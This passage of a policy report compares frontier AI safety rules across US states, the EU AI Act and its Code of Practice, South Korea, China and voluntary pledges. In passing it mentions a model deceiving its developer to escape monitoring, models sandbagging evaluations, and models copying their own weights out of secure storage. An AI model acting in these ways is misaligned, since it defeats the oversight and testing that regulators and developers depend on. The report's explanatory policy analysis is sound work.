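| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
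| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| State's first report on incidents | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

### What a company following only California's law must change

The first task for 2027 is to register in New York and Illinois. Developers will usually refile on Illinois's yearly renewal schedule, but a privately held developer may have to refile more often, since a funding round that gives a new investor 5% of the company changes the ownership list.

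The company must also report incidents faster. Suppose its engineers find convincing evidence on a Friday evening that a model has deceived the company to escape monitoring, in a way that qualifies as a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days to report it, but New York and Illinois require a report by Monday evening because weekends count toward the deadline. So the company needs someone on call with the authority to decide whether the evidence supports a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The first report can be short, and both states let the company amend it later. Including California, the company must now report the same incident to four offices in three states.

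From January 1, 2027, a company's framework must be detailed enough to satisfy New York. The company could publish a separate version for New York, but the more detailed version would also satisfy California, and having two would invite questions about why customers in one state get vaguer promises. The company must also send its summaries of internal-use risk to all three states, which means 12 filings a year instead of four on the normal quarterly schedule. It needs New York's agreement to use any other schedule. California already requires the content of these summaries and of the transparency reports, so the new work is mainly sending them and making the public summaries machine-readable.

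A frontier developer will need an auditor in 2028. A framework that satisfies New York should already satisfy Illinois, so the most expensive part will probably be keeping proof of compliance. A developer that now relies on conversations and informal approvals will have to record who reviewed each risk assessment, when, and what they decided. Starting in 2027 would be sensible, since records are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

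The fines also add up. A company that breaks a promise in a framework covering all three states could owe up to $1 million in each for a first violation, or $3 million in total. For a later violation, the maximum rises to $7 million, with $1 million owed in California and $3 million each in New York and Illinois. That is only 0.07% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. Illinois might be able to collect its share before 2028, because its penalty clause has no delayed start date and covers any large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". Read literally, the clause could apply in 2027 to a framework written for California.

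### A common standard or a patchwork

Lawyers looking at the Illinois law in July 2026 disagreed about where state regulation is heading. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described a common state-level model built on one template. The law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described an "emerging patchwork".

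One detailed framework and one set of risk assessments can cover the main safety duties in all three states. Illinois took its framework wording from California and its deadline, penalties and disclosure statement, including the 5% ownership rule, from New York. It also seems to have borrowed from New York's discarded June 2025 bill. That bill required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as a model was deployed plus five years, and Illinois applies the same unusual period to audit reports.

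However, states have not always made their rules stricter by copying one another. New York gave up its deployment ban to match California but kept a shorter reporting deadline, which Illinois adopted. The common template so far combines California's weaker limits on what a company may release with New York's stricter reporting rules.

The laws look more like a patchwork in how they are administered. Each state has its own recipients and renewal dates, and New York can add requirements by regulation. The states' clauses on federal standards have also begun to diverge. A federal incident-reporting rule could qualify as a substitute in California and New York but not in Illinois, because SB 315 also requires the federal standard to mandate independent audits. However, Illinois would let a qualifying federal standard satisfy other parts of its act besides incident reporting.

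States could reduce some of this friction by sharing safety reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes exchanging the confidential reports through a platform that already exists for financial regulators. The RAISE Act already lets the New York office send reports to other governmental bodies. Sharing would help states that receive no reports of their own, but a developer would still have to file separately wherever the law requires it.

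Lawmakers in Michigan and Massachusetts have also proposed frontier AI bills, but neither state had enacted one by July 2026, when Davis Wright Tremaine counted Illinois as the third state with such a law. If either state copied the existing state laws, developers would have another office to notify but little new safety work. An audit requirement modelled on Illinois's would also add little work, provided one auditor's report could satisfy both states.

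Proposals in New York could cause greater differences, because they concern how safe a model must be and who may check it. S10456, a bill now in the New York State Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, would have the Department of Financial Services' office set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. That would restore part of the idea behind the deployment ban. Another proposal, RAISE Act 2.0, would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that AI companies use (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). Spangler reports that Hochul has also raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch".

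California's governor has recommended baseline safety standards too. If both states adopted such standards and measured risk in the same way, a developer could follow the stricter standard on each point. Complying would be harder if the states required different tests for the same danger, because one regulator might not accept a result that satisfied the other.

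## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: evaluation duties and enforcement

Unlike the three US state laws, the EU AI Act requires companies to test models for dangerous capabilities. Since August 2, 2025, its Article 55 has placed four duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk ("provider" is the Act's word for a developer that puts its model on the market). The European Commission gained the power to penalize companies that ignore these duties only on August 2, 2026, and it began asking companies for evidence three weeks later.

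### The four duties in Article 55

According to the text in RGPD's *Article 55*, a provider must evaluate its model using standardized protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development. It must keep track of serious incidents, report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

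The Act requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art, so the duty becomes stricter as testing methods improve. Tests that satisfied the law in 2025 could fall short in 2027 even if the text stays the same.

Providers of these models also have the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A provider must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing a model with systemic risk.

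The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act delayed the rules on high-risk systems, meaning AI for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, but did not postpone the evaluation duties or enforcement described in this section. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The same announcement confirmed that enforcement against providers of general-purpose models would start on August 2, 2026, as planned.

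### How the Code turns the duties into steps

For companies that sign it, the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies how long testing should take and what result should stop a release, which Article 55 does not.

A signatory starts with a safety and security framework, the EU counterpart of the frontier AI framework in the US state laws. The framework must set out:

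- the points in development at which the company will run quick, often automated tests
- how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable
- the safeguards that each level of risk would call for
- who in the company is responsible for managing risk
- when the company expects to build a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any it already has

The US state laws don't require a forecast like the last one. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least once a year, the company must reassess whether the framework is adequate and record any times it failed to follow the framework.

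For each systemic risk, the company normally defines risk tiers, which are levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so the company decides in advance what would make a model more dangerous. For biological weapons, the company might define one tier as a model that speeds up a trained biologist's work and a higher tier as one that guides a novice to a working pathogen. The company compares its test results with the tiers and leaves a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model or the safeguards fail.

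A signatory may keep developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary hold back, restrict or recall it. This rule resembles the deployment ban that New York repealed in March 2026, except that the company judges the risks first, using its own criteria.

The company does have to justify those criteria to the AI Office, so it has less freedom than under SB 53. If a company set its threshold for biological danger far too high, the AI Office, unlike an Illinois auditor, could argue that the company had failed to mitigate systemic risk as Article 55 requires.

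The Code is also more specific about cybersecurity, requiring signatories to state which attackers their defenses are meant to stop. The list must include insiders and criminal groups, which the Code describes as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders include the model itself, so the company must guard against it copying its own weights out of secure storage. A company need not protect a model in this way if anyone can already download a more capable one. A first report of a serious incident is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

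### Testing and outside evaluators

Before a model goes on the market, a signatory must test it with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behavior. The testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, with at least the skill of a plausible attacker. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

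Testers need more access to a model than an ordinary customer has. Where appropriate, they should be able to see its internal activity and written reasoning, and to use a version with the fewest safeguards. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still have the knowledge to fulfil them, and someone could later find a way around the refusals. Testers also need computing power, staff and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and test methods, so a company could defend a shorter one for a test it has run many times.

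Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access and time of their own. They may not depend on the company financially, and the company may not control their conclusions. The Code allows two exceptions:

- **Similar models.** The company can skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that qualifies as a safe point of comparison, usually because it has been through the full process. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It also must not open up materially different ways of causing harm.
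- **No evaluator available.** The company can go ahead if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then count the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. It should rarely cover a new flagship, which companies usually release because it outperforms the last one. A shortage of evaluators could excuse more launches. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, says that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

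After releasing a model, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the similar-model exception applies. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

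### The model report

The company puts its results in a model report and gives it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what circumstances would undermine that conclusion. It must include all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did as well as how it scored. The report also covers any available reports by outside evaluators and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

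For its most capable models, a signatory must normally update the report at least every six months. It must also finish a new assessment before releasing any change that would materially undermine its case for the model's safety, such as giving the model powerful new tools.

Suppose a signatory has no outside evaluator and wants to launch a flagship model in the EU on Monday, March 1, 2027. It could hold a public call for evaluators from January 4 to January 29 and have them test the model from February 1 to February 26. That would leave a weekend to study the results and fix any problems, so a careful company would start in 2026. The signatory must approve its framework by February 15. The model report is due by March 1, but a company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can file a shorter interim report first and the full one by March 22, 15 business days later.

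The company can launch without waiting for the AI Office to reply, so the EU system isn't a licensing scheme. A model can reach the public before any official has read the evidence for its safety.

### What signing the Code changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

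The main benefit of signing the Code is predictability. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A signatory that follows it therefore knows roughly what evidence the AI Office will want, and the Commission promises it less paperwork than with other methods. Signatories also sit on a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. According to Christoph, the Commission also promises in its guidelines to trust signatories more, and tells other companies to expect more requests for information and to answer in more detail.

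The Code states that it is a guide and that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that follows every step could therefore still be found in breach of Article 55, although the Commission would find it awkward to penalize conduct it had endorsed as adequate.

Meta has the same four duties as the signatories and can choose its own methods, but under *Article 55* it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, for example, so Meta could rely on its own staff to test a model. It would then have to show that purely internal testing reflects the state of the art, even though the Code that its main competitors signed normally requires outside tests. The easiest way to show this would probably be to compare its practices with the Code's, step by step, and explain each difference.

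### The Code's four risks and the US states' list

Signatories must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. The US state laws define catastrophic risk with a list that overlaps with the Code's but is narrower in several places.

| Danger | EU Code of Practice | US state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by making weapons much easier to obtain | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |
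| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by human attackers | A model carries out an attack without meaningful human oversight |
| Other serious crimes by a model | No separate category | Murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight |
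| Manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | No separate category |
| Minimum harm | No fixed figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |

The Code's cyberattack risk includes a model that helps a skilled criminal break into hospital networks, even if the criminal directs every step. The states' cyberattack category covers only attacks that the model carries out largely on its own. A company that designed its tests around the state definition could measure how well a model hacks unaided without measuring how much it helps a human hacker.

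The state laws have no counterpart to the EU Code's risk of harmful manipulation. A model that can hold millions of tailored conversations and shift how people vote might change the result of an election without injuring anyone or damaging property, so the risk would not count as catastrophic in California, New York or Illinois. A signatory of the EU Code must assess that risk and define measurable tiers for it. A company may use other criteria for risks outside the Code's four if tiers don't fit, but it must use tiers for manipulation. This requirement may be hard to apply, since persuasion has no natural dividing line comparable to the ability to make a working pathogen.

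Signatories must also look beyond the four risks for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include threats to privacy, mental health and the environment, and the concentration of power. Companies have some room to leave these out, because whether one counts as a systemic risk for a particular model depends partly on whether it comes from the advanced capabilities of the most powerful models.

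### Confidential reports in Europe, public ones in the US

The public does not see most of what companies write for the AI Office. The Act requires the Commission to keep information it obtains under Article 55, including trade secrets, confidential. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

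The US state laws emphasize publication more. A large frontier developer must publish its framework and transparency reports whether or not anyone expects this to reduce risk. State officials also receive some confidential reports, but the laws don't require a company to send them full test results before release.

The AI Office sees more than readers of the California documents do, including sample outputs, the company's forecasts and its development plans. Companies may redact the model report they send to the Office only where national security laws require it. But outside researchers, who might notice a weak test that an overworked official would miss, can't read the report. Europeans also benefit from the US rules, because they can read the transparency reports that companies post under California law.

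### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Office can now use four articles of the Act against a provider.

| Article | Power | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The information is needed to assess compliance, or the Act's scientific panel needs it for its work |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, if necessary through independent experts | The information already supplied is insufficient, or the Office is investigating systemic risk |
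| 93 | Request changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a misleading answer. A company may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they submit.

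The EU differs most clearly from the US states in its power to evaluate models. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, after the AI Office has consulted the AI Board. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also require the company to switch off logging, so that it can't see which tests they run. When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

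The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties on documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but not with Article 55. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern. On a literal reading, it could not use these clauses to make a company run a missing bioweapons test. It could still fine the company for not running the test, because the fines cover infringements of the Act more generally.

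Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without first opening formal proceedings. It must find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. In less urgent cases, a provider can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can settle the case by making them binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law.

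*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU cap also applies to a company that ignores a request for information, answers misleadingly or refuses access to its model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing. The Commission normally must act within five years of the end of the conduct.

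### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

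The Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on September 1, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. They went to more than 30 providers. One set concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models, and the other concerned copyright and transparency, with a focus on companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary of their training content. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, writes that the Commission sent the requests on September 1, but that appears to be the date it announced them.

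The requests went to more companies than appear on the Commission's list of signatories, so some must have gone to companies that had not signed the full Code. The Commission also used its new powers to send requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests to these two companies followed incidents involving their AI agents. It quotes Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

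So far the requests have led to more questions and a public warning. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It does not appear to have announced a fine, a formal proceeding or an Article 92 model evaluation by early December.

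That pace is not unusual for the Commission. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect but fined no one in the first year. Christoph says those early cases still led platforms to take the law more seriously.

### Companies' own declarations and the Office's power to test

In November, the policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example about training compute and test results, and to follow up the information requests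 with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

The letter correctly describes how the system normally works. A company notifies the Commission that its model is covered, chooses its risk tiers, appoints its outside evaluators and writes its own model report. It also draws the random samples that are supposed to let officials check its results. The requests sent in August are for more statements from the same companies, although a misleading answer can now bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

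But the Act allows the AI Office to check those statements. If a company reports that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, the Office can obtain the model, remove its safeguards and run the test again. None of the three US state laws gives officials a comparable power. The Office has also launched a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on general-purpose models, which give it sources besides the companies.

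The Commission may lack staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to support testing, and can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. These advisers add expertise, but testing a frontier model properly also takes engineers, computing power and several weeks of work for each serious risk.

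The AI Office wouldn't need to test every model, because a company that expects officials to repeat even a few of its tests has a reason to report all of them honestly. That reason is weak while the Office has not yet completed a public evaluation, so the first one would also give developers of other models more reason to report honestly.

Speed will be a problem even with more staff. The Office has to consult the AI Board, set a deadline for access and run its tests, but the company may replace the model within months. An evaluation could easily finish after the model has left the market. The results could still support a fine, because the Commission has five years to penalize a company for a misleading answer or an inadequate test.

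## South Korea, China and the international commitments

Outside the United States and the European Union, few rules require a frontier developer to do safety work it would not otherwise do. South Korea has a law aimed at the largest AI systems, but it overlaps heavily with the EU AI Act. China assesses AI services before public release, mainly for forbidden content. International commitments consist of company pledges and agreements between states, and no regulator can fine a developer under either.

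| Instrument | Addressed to | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Operators of very large AI systems | In force since January 2026, with a grace period on fines |
| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in China | In force since August 2023 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 20 companies | Voluntary |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Any developer of advanced AI | Voluntary |
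| Council of Europe AI convention | States | Signed, but no ratifications as of March 2026 |
| Manchester Compact | States | Proposed by the UK |
| Technology Stability Board | States | Proposed by Canada |
| Australian frontier AI law | Frontier developers operating in Australia | Planned |

### South Korea's safety duty

South Korea began enforcing its AI Basic Act on January 22, 2026. Jie (2026) called South Korea the first country to formally set safety requirements for frontier systems in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, although the EU's duties had applied since August 2025. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the act, presents it mainly as a way to help the domestic AI industry grow. The act sets safety requirements for what Korean law calls high-performance AI, and it also covers sensitive uses of AI and the labeling of generated content.

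Article 32 contains the safety duty. According to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), an article on the technology site ZDNet Korea, an operator must identify, assess and reduce risks while it develops and runs the system. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

김 reports that the act's implementing decree limits this duty to systems that meet three conditions. The system's training must have used at least 10^26 cumulative operations. The system must use the most advanced AI technology. It must also raise concern about broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

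The compute figure matches the one in the US state laws, but the other two conditions make the Korean rule narrower. In California, a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model once its training passes the threshold, even if competitors have since released more advanced models. In Korea, the developer of such a model could argue that it no longer uses the most advanced technology. A company and the ministry may also disagree about whether a system meets the third condition, which depends on how much harm it could do.

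For a system that does qualify, the ministry's detailed rules matter more than the short text of Article 32. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft notice with these deadlines for submitting results:

- three months after confirmation that the duty applies
- one month after a material change or the appearance of a new risk
- seven days after a serious incident
- every year after the first submission

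Under that draft, an operator whose system came under the duty on March 1, 2027 would submit its first results by June 1. If a serious incident followed on July 1, the operator would have to report it by July 8. New York and Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, so a developer reporting the same event in all three places would already have written most of its Korean report.

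### The local representative and the grace period

The act also applies to AI systems abroad if they affect users or markets in South Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The act requires some foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a domestic representative, whose tasks include submitting the safety results under Article 32.

Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* lists three alternative triggers in the draft decree:

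- total revenue of 1 trillion won, about $750 million
- annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won, about $7.5 million
- an average of 1 million daily users in Korea over three months

The second trigger is low for this industry. A company with $500 million in revenue, California's threshold for a large frontier developer, would exceed it 66 times over if all that revenue came from AI. The representative rule can therefore apply to companies far too small for the heavier US duties, including companies that have never trained a frontier model. The US International Trade Administration advises American AI, cloud and software companies that serve Korean users from abroad to check whether it applies to them.

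The government planned a grace period of at least one year when it set out the decree in September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. A one-year period would run until late January 2027. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that South Korea has spent the first year on guidance rather than punishment, and that Amazon Web Services praised this approach as an example for other countries. Amazon has an interest in that view because it sells AI services in many of the countries writing such rules.

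The fines will be small even after the grace period. The act caps them at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, or 0.004% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. They apply only to three failures: not telling users that a product uses AI where the act requires it, not appointing a representative, and not obeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. A company that neglects its risk assessment therefore cannot be fined until the ministry has investigated and issued an order, and the company has disobeyed it.

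### What Korea adds for a company that already follows EU law

Article 32 goes further than California's SB 53 in one respect, because it directly requires operators to reduce the risks they find, not just to follow their own frameworks. But the EU AI Act already imposes that duty on developers of models with systemic risk, and its compute threshold is a tenth of South Korea's.

A developer that sells in both markets can use the same tests and safeguards for South Korea, so the Korean rules add little safety work. It would then prepare a submission for the ministry, on a separate schedule, and appoint a representative if necessary. It should check that its assessment covers more than mass casualties, because the Korean decree mentions fundamental rights, which signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are already supposed to consider.

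For a company that sells in South Korea and the US but stays out of the EU, however, Article 32 would impose a new legal duty to mitigate risk, though with a weak penalty.

### What China tests for

China's main rules on chatbots and similar services are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that only researches a model or uses it internally, however powerful the model is.

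A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company sends the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) an assessment report and material such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials can test the service before the file goes to the national office. This filing works much like a license, because a company cannot safely launch until the authorities accept it. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter local registration.

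TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee published in February 2024, lists the 31 risks the assessment covers, in five groups. They include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, and violations of other people's rights. A provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

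Two further tests require the model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second test stops a company from passing by making its model reject every sensitive topic. A national standard with a similar structure replaced the document in November 2025.

These tests measure how a model responds to an ordinary user. A frontier evaluation, as the EU uses the term, measures what the model can do when a skilled tester removes its safeguards. A model that is capable of providing instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, but reliably refuses to, could pass the Chinese refusal test. A European evaluator would still record a dangerous capability and assess how easily someone could bypass the refusal. TC260-003 mentioned longer-term dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but set no pass mark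 for them.

The measures mostly bind Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models to the public in mainland China, so they do not have to file there. If a foreign service reaches Chinese users without complying, the authorities can have it blocked.

### China's deadlines for cybersecurity incidents

China also sets the shortest reporting deadlines an AI company could face. The CAC's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures* took effect on November 1, 2025. They cover organizations that build or run networks in China or provide services over them, and they sort incidents into four levels of severity. Organizations must report incidents at the second-lowest level or above. That level includes a leak of more than 1 million people's personal information.

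An ordinary operator must report such an incident to the provincial CAC within four hours. An operator of critical information infrastructure, such as a power grid or a major bank, has one hour. The operator must then submit a full account of the causes, response and lessons within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

China's four-hour deadline is far shorter than New York's 72 hours, but it applies to different events. The theft of a Chinese chatbot's user database is a cybersecurity incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, without damaging any network or data, probably isn't one, although it can be a critical safety incident in California. The Chinese deadline would therefore determine how fast a company reports a hack of its Chinese service, but it would not affect most of the events that the US state laws were written to reveal.

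### Whether Chinese developers publish safety frameworks

China's generative AI measures don't require developers to publish a frontier AI framework like the one California requires. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised one when they joined the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies, which did not include these three.

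The closest Chinese equivalent at that time was the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, the same basic method as the thresholds in American companies' frameworks. But it proposes a method for developers in general and doesn't commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

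Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had also signed domestic safety commitments through an industry association in December 2024. They promised to test their models and to be more open about safety. But the commitments don't specify how dangerous a model would have to be for a particular company to hold it back, which is the most useful information a frontier framework can contain.

### The Seoul commitments

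The companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

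As written, this is stricter than any of the three US state laws, none of which prohibits releasing a dangerous model. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the commitments don't create a body to check them. CSIS rates the Seoul text as one of the two lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and suggests that the text reflects negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The text also lacks the whistleblower protections found in most of the other frameworks.

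Companies have a mixed record on their promise to publish frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Some companies were late. xAI, for example, had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and published its final version that August. The eight signatories without a framework included Mistral AI and the three Chinese companies. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code, which does not always require a company to publish even a summary of its framework.

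The published frameworks also varied in quality. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, which shows that a company could say it had a framework even if the document covered little of what the criteria called for. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 documents would have reached only 52%. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its Seoul promise, because the criteria are demanding and much more specific than the promise was.

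The promise to publish is the easiest to check. It is much harder to establish whether a company would hold back a profitable model, because outsiders rarely learn which models it decided not to build or release, or why.

### How a statute gives a pledge force

A company that breaks the Seoul commitments faces bad publicity but no penalty. It can face a penalty if it has repeated the promise in a document that a statute requires it to follow, such as a large developer's framework under California's SB 53.

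The attorney general cannot sue over the Seoul pledge itself, but can seek a penalty if a company repeats a Seoul promise in its framework and then breaks it. A company could leave the promise not to deploy out of its framework and still describe its thresholds and mitigations as California requires. The Seoul promises remain voluntary for signatories that do not count as large frontier developers, because they have no enforceable framework under the state laws.

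Their similarity to the pledge helped the statutes pass. CSIS compared nine texts and found that all of them included a safety framework, risk assessment, mitigation and publication. It also found that the state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the more demanding ones failed. Companies took part in the lawmaking directly. Anthropic, for example, published a model transparency framework in 2025 that it recommended to legislators as the basis for a law.

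In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a newer pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a voluntary step toward a self-regulation standard but notes that it leaves questions open. A company that copied the pledge's promises into a California framework would make those enforceable there too, even though the federal government had asked only for a voluntary commitment.

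### Hiroshima reports and the Council of Europe convention

The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies that take part answer a standard questionnaire in seven sections, including how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers online. About 20 organizations had reported by spring 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

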